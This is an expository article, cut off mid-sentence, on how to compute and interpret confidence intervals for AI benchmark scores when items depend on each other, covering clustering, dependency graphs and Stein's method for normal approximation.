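# Confidence intervals for AI benchmark scores when items depend on each other: what central limit theorems for dependency graphs justify

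## What does a confidence interval on a benchmark score claim?

A benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do, such as solving mathematics problems, answering questions about a passage of text, or repairing bugs in a software repository. The system attempts every task, and its benchmark score is the average of its grades, which come from an answer key, a person or another AI model. The score would have been somewhat different with other tasks of the same kind. It would often differ even on a second run of the same tasks, because most language models choose their words partly at random. A confidence interval is a range around the score whose width reflects how large these differences tend to be.

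Many published benchmark scores come without a confidence interval. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark articles from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures. AI companies sometimes draw error bars, but these nearly always extend one standard error to each side, as Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026). Such bars correspond to about 68% confidence, rather than the 95% customary elsewhere.

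The usual method for computing a 95% interval treats the tasks as independent. Real tasks often depend on each other, as can happen when ten questions concern one passage or a single AI model grades everything. Mathematicians have proved theorems about when the method still works for an average of dependent quantities, but how these theorems apply to a benchmark depends on what the interval is for.

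### The interval for independent items

An item is a question, task or scenario in an evaluation, together with its grade. The score on item $i$ is $X_i$, the number of items is $n$, and the average score is $\bar X$. The target is the quantity the interval should contain, such as the system's expected accuracy over all questions of a certain kind. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of $\bar X$ over repeated evaluations.

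The central limit theorem connects these quantities. In the textbook version that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, quote, the scores are independent draws from one distribution (statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed") with mean $\mu$ and finite variance $\sigma^2$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of $\sqrt{n}(\bar X-\mu)$ then approaches a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The individual scores need not look normal at all; they may be nothing but zeros and ones. Since a normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, the i.i.d. interval is

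$$\bar X \pm 1.96\,\frac{S}{\sqrt n},$$

where $S^2$ is the variance of the observed scores. It stands in for the unknown $\sigma^2$, and a result called Slutsky's theorem permits the substitution as long as $S^2$ converges to $\sigma^2$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this interval for language model evaluations with unrelated questions.

A system that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly has an accuracy of 0.7. For pass/fail items, the variance is the accuracy times one minus the accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is the square root of 0.21/1,000, or 0.0145. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.028, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%.

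The 95% describes the procedure, not this particular range. If many evaluators each drew their own 1,000 questions and computed their own interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target. The share that actually contain it is called the coverage. Arawjo considers the distinction between the procedure and a single range pedantic for everyday decisions, which is fair, but it is useful to researchers because they can measure coverage by simulating evaluations with a known target and counting how many intervals contain it. Bowyer and colleagues did this for independent pass/fail items, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval had a coverage of 92.5%, and the shortfall faded as the number of items rose. The nominal 95% therefore slightly overstates coverage on small benchmarks, even when the items are independent.

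### What dependence does to the variance

The variance of an average has an exact expression that requires no independence:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\sum_{i}\operatorname{Var}(X_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)\right].$$

The covariance of two items is positive when success on one tends to go with success on the other. If the items are independent, every covariance is zero, and with a common variance $\sigma^2$ the expression reduces to $\sigma^2/n$. The i.i.d. interval uses only the first sum. With 1,000 items, that sum has 1,000 terms and the second has 999,000, so covariances too small to notice in any single pair can still make up most of the total.

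The simplest pattern of dependence is a set of equal clusters. A cluster is a group of items that may depend on each other but not on items outside the group, and its source is whatever its members have in common, such as a passage or a template. Suppose that each cluster has $m$ items, that every item has variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two items in the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, the intraclass correlation. Their covariance is then $\rho\sigma^2$. Each of the $n$ items has $m-1$ companions, so the second sum contains $n(m-1)$ terms that are not zero, and

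$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is the true variance of the average divided by the variance it would have if the items were independent. It equals 1 when $\rho=0$ and $m$ when $\rho=1$. When $\rho=1$, all the items in a cluster succeed or fail together, so each cluster counts as a single observation.

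Suppose the 1,000 questions come from 200 passages with five questions each, and the intraclass correlation is 0.25. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, so the evaluation is as informative as one with 500 independent questions. The correct standard error is 0.0145 times the square root of 2, or 0.0205, and the interval widens to between 66.0% and 74.0%. The narrower i.i.d. interval has an actual coverage of about 83%, even if the distribution of the average is exactly normal. When clusters differ in size, evaluators usually use a clustered standard error, which estimates the covariances from the data. On one reading benchmark in Miller's comparison, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the i.i.d. one.

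The formula also shows when adding items stops helping. With clusters of a fixed size, the variance still falls in proportion to $1/n$, but it is larger by a constant factor. If the entire benchmark is one cluster, then $m=n$ and the variance approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ as the evaluator adds items. A global factor, such as the leniency of a single grader who scores every item, creates this kind of dependence.

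### Three requirements for honest coverage

Let $\theta$ be the target, $s$ the true standard deviation of the average, and $\widehat{SE}$ the standard error that the evaluator computes from the data. The interval contains the target exactly when the following ratio lies between −1.96 and 1.96:

$$\frac{\bar X-\theta}{\widehat{SE}}=\left[\frac{\bar X-E\bar X}{s}+\frac{E\bar X-\theta}{s}\right]\times\frac{s}{\widehat{SE}}.$$

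Three things have to hold for the interval to contain the target 95% of the time. The average must be centred on the target, so that $E\bar X-\theta$ is zero or small beside $s$. The standardised error, $(\bar X-E\bar X)/s$, must be close to normal. And the standard error must be estimated well, so that $s/\widehat{SE}$ is near 1. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) traces low coverage mainly to intervals that are too narrow or not centred on the true value. A central limit theorem addresses only the second condition, normality. It does not correct for a biased choice of questions or supply the standard error. In the example with 200 passages, the i.i.d. interval misses the target one time in six, however close to normal the average is.

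When a benchmark score is biased, adding more items chosen in the same way lowers the confidence interval's coverage. Suppose the choice of questions shifts the expected score 1.45 percentage points from the target, which is one standard error at 1,000 items. Coverage then drops from 95% to 83%. With 4,000 items, the standard error halves, so the same bias equals two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment with biased selection, in which the sampling favoured, by about two to one, AI responses that users had rejected. When 5% of the items had labels, the correlation between an item's selection and its outcome was only 0.029 in magnitude, yet the resulting bias matched that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. Leaked questions can also bias a score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*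 (2025) lists independence between the evaluation data and the model among the conditions for estimating expected error. Training a model on the test questions violates this condition, so its score may be very precise but measure the wrong quantity.

The normal approximation and the standard error can fail together, even when items are independent. If a system passes all of 20 items, the observed variance is zero and the i.i.d. interval is the single point 100%, although 20 passes don't show that the system can never fail. Bowyer and colleagues found this problem in real results from a small tool-use benchmark.

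### The target decides what counts as random

A standard deviation "over repeated evaluations" is defined only once we specify what changes from one evaluation to the next. Each repetition might use new answers to the same questions, new questions, a new grader, or a newly trained copy of the model, and each choice means estimating a different quantity.

The narrowest claim is about accuracy on a fixed list of questions. Only the system's answers can vary between repetitions, so if the system always gives the same answers, its accuracy on the list is known exactly and has a standard error of zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this variation in answers prediction noise and considers it sufficient only when the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test with a published question list. In other cases, the variation from the choice of questions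 must be included too. In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 random true/false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 across random sets of questions, so the lead of 2 is no evidence that the second model is better at such questions.

Miller's framework takes the broader view. It treats the questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", and the target is the average score over that population. The score on question $i$ splits into $s_i=x_i+\epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the average the system would reach if it answered that question again and again, and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one attempt. The variance of the benchmark score is then

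$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)+E[\sigma_i^2]}{n},$$

with $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the luck on question $i$. Miller works out a case in which the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so that $\operatorname{Var}(x)=1/12$ and $E[\sigma_i^2]=1/6$. On 1,000 questions with one answer each, this gives a standard error of 1.58 percentage points for the population target and 1.29 for the fixed list. With ten answers per question, averaged before the analysis, the figures are 1.00 and 0.41. Further answers would drive the fixed-list figure towards zero, but the other cannot fall below 0.91, because the selection of questions remains a matter of chance.

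The US standards agency NIST has adopted the same distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, illustrates them with GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In that example, the ordinary i.i.d. interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

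The super-population, the larger set of questions from which a benchmark's questions are treated as a random sample, is an assumption. No one actually drew the questions from it. Benchmark builders take them from examinations, websites and hired experts, and in Bean and colleagues' review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking what was easy to get. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) defends the assumption on the grounds that conclusions about a "question universe" should still hold if someone built a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty. That is a sensible goal, but it makes the interval conditional on the assumption. The interval accounts for chance in which questions were drawn, but not for any systematic difference between the questions collected and the questions that matter.

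A still broader target averages over graders and training runs as well. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) trained the language model BERT repeatedly to test whether an improvement belonged to a training method or merely to one trained copy. Its intervals therefore treat both the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) and the test examples as random. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats items and prompt wordings as random but the grading model and the sampling temperature as fixed, reasoning that evaluators pick graders deliberately and seldom want to generalise to a population of them. Messing's interval nonetheless includes a term for the differences between graders, which makes it wide enough for a claim about new ones. When it is applied to a fixed panel of graders, its coverage is 99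 to 100%. An interval's coverage can therefore also exceed its stated level because its target is broader than the question.

What happens when an evaluator decides to hold a shared factor fixed follows from the law of total covariance. For two items that share a grader $G$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j)=E\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_j\mid G)\bigr]+\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(E[X_i\mid G],\,E[X_j\mid G]\bigr).$$

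The last term is the dependence that comes from not knowing whether the grader will be lenient or strict. If every repetition uses the same grader, that term drops out, and if the grader was the only link between the items, they become independent. The target also changes, from the system's expected score across graders to its expected score from this grader. The i.i.d. interval may be correct for the second quantity, but a reader who takes it as an interval for the first will be misled. Much of the disagreement over whether benchmark items are independent comes from different choices about what to hold fixed across repetitions.

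### Why the sampling design matters

Passages and templates raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2022; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2023), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argue that the need to adjust depends on how the clusters were sampled, not on whether scores within a cluster correlate, which is what many analysts check. In their framework, each cluster in the population enters the sample with probability $q$, and units from the chosen clusters then enter with a second probability. If $q=1$, the data are a simple random sample of units from all clusters, and their average needs no adjustment, however strongly the units in a cluster resemble each other. If $q$ is close to zero, the sample contains a few clusters out of many, and the adjustment is necessary because other clusters would have given different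 results.

The running example shows how much this matters. All four rows below have 700 correct answers out of 1,000, and the first three have an intraclass correlation of 0.25.

| How the evaluator obtained the items | What the target averages over | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew 1,000 questions one by one from a bank with hundreds of questions on each of 200 passages | All questions in the bank | 1.45 | 67.2% to 72.8% |
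| Drew 200 passages from a very large stock, then five questions on each | All questions on all passages in the stock | 2.05 | 66.0% to 74.0% |
| Took 200 passages as given and drew five questions on each | All questions on those 200 passages | 1.25 | 67.5% to 72.5% |
| Took the 1,000 questions as given; the system always repeats its answers | Those 1,000 questions | 0 | 70.0% exactly |

The 1.25 in the third row comes from differences between passages no longer contributing to the variance, which leaves a fraction $1-\rho$ of the i.i.d. variance. Scores from the first design would look much like scores from the second. Abadie and colleagues state formally that the data contain no information about $q$, so deciding whether to adjust for clustered sampling requires knowing how the sample was drawn.

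They also reject the common advice to adjust for clustering whenever it makes a difference, because the adjustment can make the standard error much too large. In their analysis of 2.6 million US census records, which relates earnings to college attendance, the standard error was 0.0269 with clustering by state and 0.0012 without clustering. Their estimator, which accounts for every state being in the data, gave 0.0035. For samples that contain a sizeable fraction of all clusters, they combine the two kinds of estimate in proportion to that fraction.

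The older textbook view in econometrics is that each cluster has its own random effect, drawn anew in every imagined repetition, so an average needs the adjustment even in a plain random sample. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Drawing new cluster effects in every repetition means that the target extends beyond the clusters at hand, and someone with that target should adjust.

In most reading benchmarks, the passages clearly stand for a practically unlimited supply, so $q$ is near zero and the evaluator should treat each passage as a cluster. Miller counts 588 passages behind the 9,622 questions of DROP, a reading comprehension test, and hardly anyone cares about those passages in particular. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and its 2,500 items could be grouped by problem or by language. The problems are a sample from countless similar ones, so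 clustering by problem is right. If the claim is about average accuracy in those ten languages, they are a complete set and no adjustment for language is needed, even if the system does much worse in some than in others. A developer who wants to make a claim about an eleventh language needs to cluster by language too, which gives ten clusters.

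## What is a dependency graph, and how is one drawn for an evaluation?

Clustering works when items fall into separate groups, but in many evaluations the groups overlap. Each MGSM item shares its problem with nine other items and its language with 249 others, so an evaluator who wants to account for both links has to put the whole benchmark into one cluster. Mathematicians describe such overlaps with a dependency graph, a network with one point for each item and a line, or edge, between any two items that may depend on each other.

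### The definition

Take any two sets of items, $I$ and $J$, with no item in common and no edge running between them. The graph is a dependency graph if, for every such choice,

$$(X_i)_{i\in I}\ \text{ is independent of }\ (X_j)_{j\in J}.$$

Knowing every score in $I$ must not change the probability of any combination of scores in $J$. Baldi and Rinott developed the notion of a dependency graph in 1989, along with the first explicit error bounds that use it, as Cai, Shao and Zhang note in *Refined Berry-Esseen bounds under local dependence* (2026).

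Two items with an edge between them are neighbours. The neighbourhood of item $i$, written $N_i$, consists of the item and all its neighbours. The maximum degree $D$ is the largest number of neighbours any item has, so the largest neighbourhood contains $D+1$ items. A graph without edges has $D=0$, and it is a dependency graph exactly when all the scores are independent.

Authors differ on whether to count an item as its own neighbour, which can cause trouble when comparing their formulas. Ross (2011), in *Fundamentals of Stein's method*, uses $D$ for the size of the largest neighbourhood, including the item itself, so independent items have $D=1$. Janisch and Lehéricy (2023), in *Berry–Esseen-type estimates for random variables with a sparse dependency graph*, leave the item out, and $D+1$ appears throughout their bounds. *Mod-φ convergence, II* (2017) suggests imagining a loop at each point,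 which makes every item its own neighbour.

The graph shows which items may depend on each other but not how strongly. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, consider this an advantage, because it is often easy to tell whether two observations have anything in common but usually hard to estimate how strongly they depend on each other.

### Why independent pairs are not enough

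The definition concerns whole sets of items, so checking the items two at a time is not enough. In 1988 Janson constructed sequences in which any two variables are independent but the central limit theorem fails. In one of them, as Janisch and Lehéricy report, the standardised sum converges to 0 instead of to a normal distribution. This can happen even though a standardised sum always has variance 1, because the variance can come from rare, large values. For example, a variable that equals 0 except for one time in a million, when it equals 1,000 or −1,000, has variance 1. According to Bradley (1989), in *A Stationary, Pairwise Independent, Absolutely Regular Sequence*, the individual variables in Janson's counterexamples can have any distribution with a finite variance.

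A simpler example of the same kind resembles a real type of evaluation, the consistency test. An evaluator asks a system one yes/no question in 45 different wordings. Each of the 990 pairs of answers is an item that scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. Suppose the system answers by tossing a fair coin each time. Knowing that answers 1 and 2 agree then gives no information about whether answers 1 and 3 agree, so any two items are independent. All covariances are therefore zero, and the i.i.d. formula gives the correct standard error, 1.59 percentage points.

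The score is nevertheless far from normal. If answer 1 agrees with answers 2 and 3, then answers 2 and 3 must agree with each other. Even the most even split possible, 22 against 23, leaves 484 pairs in agreement, so the score cannot fall below 48.9%. That is only 0.70 standard errors below the expected 50%, and a normal variable would fall lower about 24% of the time. For $m$ wordings, let $d$ be the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers. The number of agreeing pairs exceeds its mean by $(d^2-m)/4$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(m-1)/8}$. Since $d/\sqrt m$ approaches a standard normal variable $Z$,

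$$\frac{(d^2-m)/4}{\sqrt{m(m-1)/8}}\ \longrightarrow\ \frac{Z^2-1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

With many wordings, an error bar of one standard error contains the target about 88% of the time, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The 95% interval happens to contain the target almost exactly 95% of the time, but whenever it misses, it lies above the target.

Checking that every three items are independent would not be enough either. If the evaluator splits the wordings into two equal groups and scores only pairs with one answer from each group, then any three items are independent, but the standardised score converges to the product of two independent normal variables, which is not normal. Raič (2025), in *A completion of counterexamples to the classical central limit theorem*, proves that counterexamples with any three variables independent exist for every non-constant score distribution with finite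 variance. *A strictly stationary, N-tuplewise independent counterexample to the central limit theorem* (2008) constructs counterexamples for groups of any fixed size. Finding zero correlation between every pair of items therefore does not justify leaving out all the edges.

### Which edges to draw

A safer method is to draw the graph from how the scores are produced. The evaluator lists the random ingredients of each score, such as the passage, the template, the grader and the randomness in a single attempt, and draws an edge between any two items that share an ingredient. If the ingredients are independent of each other, the result is always a dependency graph, because two sets of items with no edge between them share no ingredients, so their scores are independent as whole sets. *Mod-phi convergence I* (2013) builds dependency graphs from independent variables in this way. In Zhang and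 Amini's example, points are scattered randomly on a map, the variables are the numbers of points in various regions, and an edge joins any two regions that overlap. In the consistency test, the ingredients are the 45 answers. Each item shares an answer with 86 others, so $D=86$, although no two items are correlated.

An ingredient creates edges only if it changes from one repetition of the evaluation to the next, so a grader held fixed creates none. The evaluator therefore chooses the target before drawing the graph, and two evaluators with the same data but different targets may correctly draw different graphs.

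Leaving out an edge is an assumption that a single run cannot test, because the run yields only one score per item. Runs of many models give some indication of whether it holds. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calculated how strongly pairs of items correlate across models after adjusting for each model's overall ability. The adjusted correlation exceeded 0.20 for about 1% of pairs on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, probably because of shared templates or topics. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the figure was 0.2%. Even 1% of the pairs in a 1,000-item benchmark would give each item ten neighbours on average. These correlations also describe differences between models, so they may differ from the dependence between items over repeated evaluations of one model.

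A dependency graph stays valid when the evaluator adds unnecessary edges, because each added edge shortens the list of sets that have to be independent. Even the complete graph, which joins every item to every other, is valid for any scores. But extra edges can increase $D$, which weakens the error bounds, so Zhang and Amini call sparser graphs more interesting.

*Mod-phi convergence I* points out that there isn't always a single sparsest graph. With three wordings, the consistency test has three items, and any two of them determine the third. One edge is not enough, because the two joined items determine the remaining one. Any two of the three possible edges are enough, so there are three equally sparse graphs.

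The independence requirement can also be too strict. When an evaluator draws questions without replacement from a finite bank, each hard question drawn leaves the rest slightly easier on average, so every item depends a little on every other and only the complete graph is strictly valid. Ignoring this dependence is reasonable when the bank is large. *Weighted dependency graphs* (2016) develops a version of the theory with a weaker requirement.

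### One benchmark drawn four ways

Suppose a benchmark has twelve items, numbered 1 to 12. Its graph depends on how the evaluator produced them.

- **Clusters.** The items are three variants of each of four templates: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12.
- **Chain.** The evaluator has 13 passages in a row, and each item asks the system to compare two consecutive ones. Item 1 uses passages 1 and 2, item 2 uses passages 2 and 3, and so on.
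- **Grid.** Three graders each grade the answers to the same four questions. An item is one grade, and it shares its question with two other items and its grader with three.
- **Complete graph.** Twelve unrelated questions go to one grader, and the target is the expected score across graders of that kind.

The last column of the table shows each design extended to 1,200 items. The clustered design then has 400 templates, and the grid has 400 questions with the same three graders. A connected component is a set of items that edges link together, directly or through other items.

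| Graph | Neighbours of item 5 | Edges | Connected components | D | D with 1,200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 4, 6 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Chain | 4, 6 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Grid | 2, 4, 6, 8, 11 | 30 | 1 | 5 | 401 |
| Complete graph | all 11 others | 66 | 1 | 11 | 1,199 |

In the clusters and the chain, new items bring new templates or passages, so $D$ stays the same as the benchmark grows. The degree of the grid rises because the same three graders grade every new question. It would stay at 5 if the evaluator also hired more graders, so that each grader had only four questions and each question still had three graders. *Sparse correlation and the Central Limit Theorem* (2023), a statistician's blog post, analyses designs of this kind. It gives the degree as $k+d-1$ when each rater rates $d$ objects and each object has $k$ raters. That count includes the rating itself. Excluding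 it gives $D=k+d-2$, which is 5 when $d=4$ and $k=3$. Such a grid needs its own methods for computing an interval, even when its degree is small.

The complete graph is valid even when every score is a copy of the same coin toss, in which case the average is either 0 or 1 no matter how many scores there are. So we can't prove from this graph alone that an average is close to normal. The average may still be normal, for example if leniency varies normally across graders, but we would have to know that about the graders separately.

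### What the chain adds to clustering

A set of clusters is a dependency graph in which every connected component is complete. The chain is connected but not complete, so it falls outside this special case. Item 5 still has the same two neighbours in the chain as in the clusters of three, and $D$ is 2 in both graphs. If neighbours have correlation $\rho$, the design effect is $1+2\rho$ for clusters of three and a similar $1+2\rho(n-1)/n$ for a chain of $n$ items.

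Yet the chain has only one connected component. Items 1 and 12 are independent, but edges link them through the ten items in between. An evaluator who requires clusters with no edges between them must put all twelve items into one, which amounts to replacing the chain with the complete graph and raises $D$ from 2 to 11. The estimated clustered standard error is then zero regardless of the scores, because the evaluator computes it by summing the deviations from the average score within each cluster and squaring the totals, and with a single cluster the deviations sum to zero. A longer chain has the same problem, since even 1,200 items would form one cluster.

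Clustering the chain into pairs (items 1 and 2, items 3 and 4, and so on) avoids the zero but ignores the edge between items 2 and 3 and every second edge after it. In a long chain with $\rho=0.25$, the true design effect is 1.5, but clustering by pairs accounts for only 1.25, so the standard error is about 9% too small.

The chain has long been a standard case in probability theory. *Normal approximation under local dependence* (Chen and Shao, 2004) gives error bounds for $m$-dependent variables, where any two sets of variables more than $m$ places apart are independent. The chain has $m=1$. If each question compared three consecutive passages, $m$ would be 2 and $D$ would be 4.

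### Neighbourhoods without a graph

Many of the theorems hold under a weaker condition than a dependency graph. Ross requires only dependency neighbourhoods, meaning that each item $i$ has a set $N_i$ such that $X_i$ is independent of all the scores outside $N_i$ taken together. Cai and colleagues call this condition LD1 (for "local dependence") and write $A_i$ for the set. When they apply it to graphs, they include only the neighbours of $i$ in $A_i$, but $A_i$ must also contain $i$ itself, since a score that varies is not independent of itself.

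Ross notes that people often call dependency neighbourhoods dependency graphs, but LD1 is a weaker condition than the one a dependency graph must satisfy. Suppose the consistency test has four wordings, arranged in a ring, and the evaluator scores only the agreement between adjacent ones: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. Any three of these items are independent, so LD1 holds if the neighbourhood of each of the first two items consists of those two, and likewise for the last two. But a graph whose only edges join the first two items and the last two is not a dependency graph, because the first two scores together determine whether answers 1 and 3 agree, and so do the last two.

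The second condition, LD2, requires that for each item $i$ and each $j$ in $A_i$, there is a set $A_{ij}$ containing $A_i$ such that the pair of scores $(X_i, X_j)$ is independent of the scores of all items outside $A_{ij}$. A dependency graph always provides such sets, because the evaluator can take $A_i=N_i$ and $A_{ij}=N_i\cup N_j$.

Chen and Shao's paper uses the name LD2 for a stricter condition, which Cai and colleagues call LD2′. It requires the scores in $A_i$, taken together, to be independent of all the scores outside a set $B_i$. For a dependency graph, $B_i$ generally has to include the neighbours of neighbours, so it can contain up to $D^2+1$ items, while $A_{ij}$ never needs more than $2D$ if the graph has any edges. In a long chain, $B_i$ has at most five items and $A_{ij}$ at most four. In a grid of 100 questions and ten graders, $A_{ij}$ has at most 208 items, but $B_i$ contains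 all 1,000, because for any two grades there is a third that shares a question with one and a grader with the other. Cai and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier error bounds for dependency graphs to the size of these sets.

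## Why can a sum of dependent scores still be close to normal?

The standard proof that a sum of independent scores is close to normal uses Fourier analysis. It relies on the rule that the Fourier transform of a sum of independent variables is the product of their separate transforms. Dependence breaks this rule, so Chen and Shao consider Stein's method far more practical for dependent variables. According to *Stein's (magic) method* (2014), the statistician Charles Stein devised it for a course of lectures at Stanford because he disliked the existing proofs of another limit theorem. The method starts from an equation that only the normal distribution satisfies and measures how nearly a given variable satisfies it.

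### Stein's lemma and the Stein equation

Let $\xi_i$ be the contribution of item $i$ to the standardised error, which is its score minus its expected score, divided by $ns$, the standard deviation of the total score. The standardised error of the average is then a plain sum,

$$W=\frac{\bar X-E\bar X}{s}=\sum_i \xi_i,\qquad \xi_i=\frac{X_i-EX_i}{ns},$$

with mean 0 and variance 1. Stein's lemma is a test for normality. A variable $Z$ is standard normal exactly when

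$$E[f'(Z)]=E[Z f(Z)]$$

for every function $f$ with a bounded derivative. One direction is integration by parts. The normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi'(x)=-x\varphi(x)$, so $\int x f(x)\varphi(x)\,dx=-\int f(x)\varphi'(x)\,dx=\int f'(x)\varphi(x)\,dx$.

For a normal variable, the equation also holds for powers of $x$. With $f(x)=x$ it becomes $1=E[Z^2]$, and with $f(x)=x^2$ it becomes $2E[Z]=E[Z^3]$. Since $Z$ has mean 0, its third moment must also be 0. In the consistency test, where a system answers many wordings of one question by tossing coins, the limiting distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, but its third moment is 2.83, so it does not satisfy the second equation.

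The other direction of the lemma suggests that if the two sides are nearly equal for $W$, then $W$ should be nearly normal. The Stein equation makes this precise. Take any function $h$ whose average under $W$ we want to compare with its average under $Z$, and look for a function $f$ that solves

$$f'(w)-w f(w)=h(w)-E[h(Z)].$$

Multiplying both sides by $e^{-w^2/2}$ turns the left side into the derivative of $e^{-w^2/2}f(w)$. Integrating then gives the only bounded solution,

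$$f(w)=-e^{w^2/2}\int_w^\infty e^{-t^2/2}\bigl(h(t)-E[h(Z)]\bigr)\,dt.$$

Now put the random variable $W$ in place of $w$ and take expectations:

$$E[h(W)]-E[h(Z)]=E[f'(W)-Wf(W)].$$

The left side compares the distributions of $W$ and $Z$, but the right side involves only $W$. If $h$ equals 1 up to some point $x$ and 0 beyond it, the left side is $P(W\le x)-P(Z\le x)$, the quantity that matters for a confidence interval. Smoother functions $h$ are easier to work with, but they lead to a different distance between the two distributions.

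### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between $W$ and $Z$ is the largest value of $|E[h(W)]-E[h(Z)]|$ over all functions $h$ that satisfy $|h(x)-h(y)|\le|x-y|$, which means their slope never exceeds 1 in size. *Wasserstein-2 bounds in normal approximation under local dependence* (Fang, 2018) also gives an equivalent definition in terms of transport, as the smallest average gap between paired values of $W$ and $Z$ over all pairings that keep both distributions intact. A Wasserstein distance of 0.05 therefore means we can turn $W$ into an exactly normal variable by moving it by 0.05 standard errors on average.

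The limit on the slope of $h$ keeps the solution $f$ smooth. Ross gives the bounds $|f'|\le\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ and $|f''|\le2$. So $W$ is close to normal in Wasserstein distance if $E[f'(W)-Wf(W)]$ is small for every $f$ within these limits.

### Leaving out the neighbourhood

*A new method of normal approximation* points out that no general method exists for this last step, so each proof has to use some structure in $W$. With a dependency graph, the proof removes one neighbourhood at a time.

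Let $Y_i=\sum_{j\in N_i}\xi_j$ be the total contribution of item $i$ and its neighbours. Without them, the sum is $W-Y_i$, which contains only items independent of item $i$. Since $\xi_i$ has mean zero, $E[\xi_i f(W-Y_i)]=E[\xi_i]\,E[f(W-Y_i)]=0$, and we can subtract this zero from each term:

$$E[Wf(W)]=\sum_i E[\xi_i f(W)]=\sum_i E\bigl[\xi_i\{f(W)-f(W-Y_i)\}\bigr].$$

The difference in curly brackets is small because removing a few items out of many barely changes $W$. By Taylor's theorem it equals $Y_i f'(W)$, with an error of at most $Y_i^2$, since $|f''|\le2$. Summing over the items gives

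$$E[Wf(W)]\approx E[T f'(W)],\qquad T=\sum_i\xi_iY_i=\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_i}\xi_i\xi_j.$$

If $T$ were always 1, the right side would be $E[f'(W)]$, as in Stein's lemma. The distance from normality therefore depends on the Taylor error and on how far $T$ strays from 1:

$$d_W(W,Z)\le\sum_i E\bigl[|\xi_i|Y_i^2\bigr]+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;E|T-1|.$$

The first term is a third-moment term: it sums products of three contributions. When the $n$ items have similar variance and small neighbourhoods, each $\xi_i$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so each product is of order $n^{-3/2}$. The sum of $n$ such products shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

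The variance of $W$ is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, and pairs outside each other's neighbourhoods have zero covariance, so $E[T]=\operatorname{Var}(W)=1$. $T$ is a sum of many small products, and products from distant parts of the graph are independent, so $T$ usually obeys a law of large numbers and its fluctuations around 1 also shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

### What $T$ has to do with the standard error

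In terms of the original scores,

$$s^2T=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i\sum_{j\in N_i}(X_i-EX_i)(X_j-EX_j).$$

This is the natural estimate of the variance of the average, with one product for each pair of items that may depend on each other. An evaluator doesn't know the expected scores and has to replace them with something observed, usually the average score, which gives the neighbourhood variance estimator. Apart from that substitution, $T$ is the estimated variance divided by the true variance. If $T$ typically differs from 1 by 10%, the estimated standard error is typically off by about 5%.

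Two requirements for honest coverage, a nearly normal average and an accurate standard error, therefore depend on $T$. The consistency test fails both requirements. With 45 wordings, algebra gives $T=1+2.73\,W$ exactly, so $T$ has a standard deviation of 2.73. When the answers split most evenly, $T$ is about −0.9, which would make the estimated variance negative. This can happen even though the test's items are uncorrelated, because covariances determine only the mean of $T$, while the fluctuations of $T$ depend on products of up to four scores.

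A steady $T$ is not enough to make $W$ close to normal either. If every score is a copy of one fair coin toss, the graph is complete, $W$ is either −1 or 1, and every $Y_i$ equals $W$, so $T=W^2=1$ always. But the third-moment term stays at 1 however many items there are, because leaving out any item's neighbourhood removes the entire sum.

### Ross's theorem

To use the bound, we need to replace $Y_i$ and $T$ with quantities that are easier to calculate. In terms of the maximum degree $D$, Ross proves that

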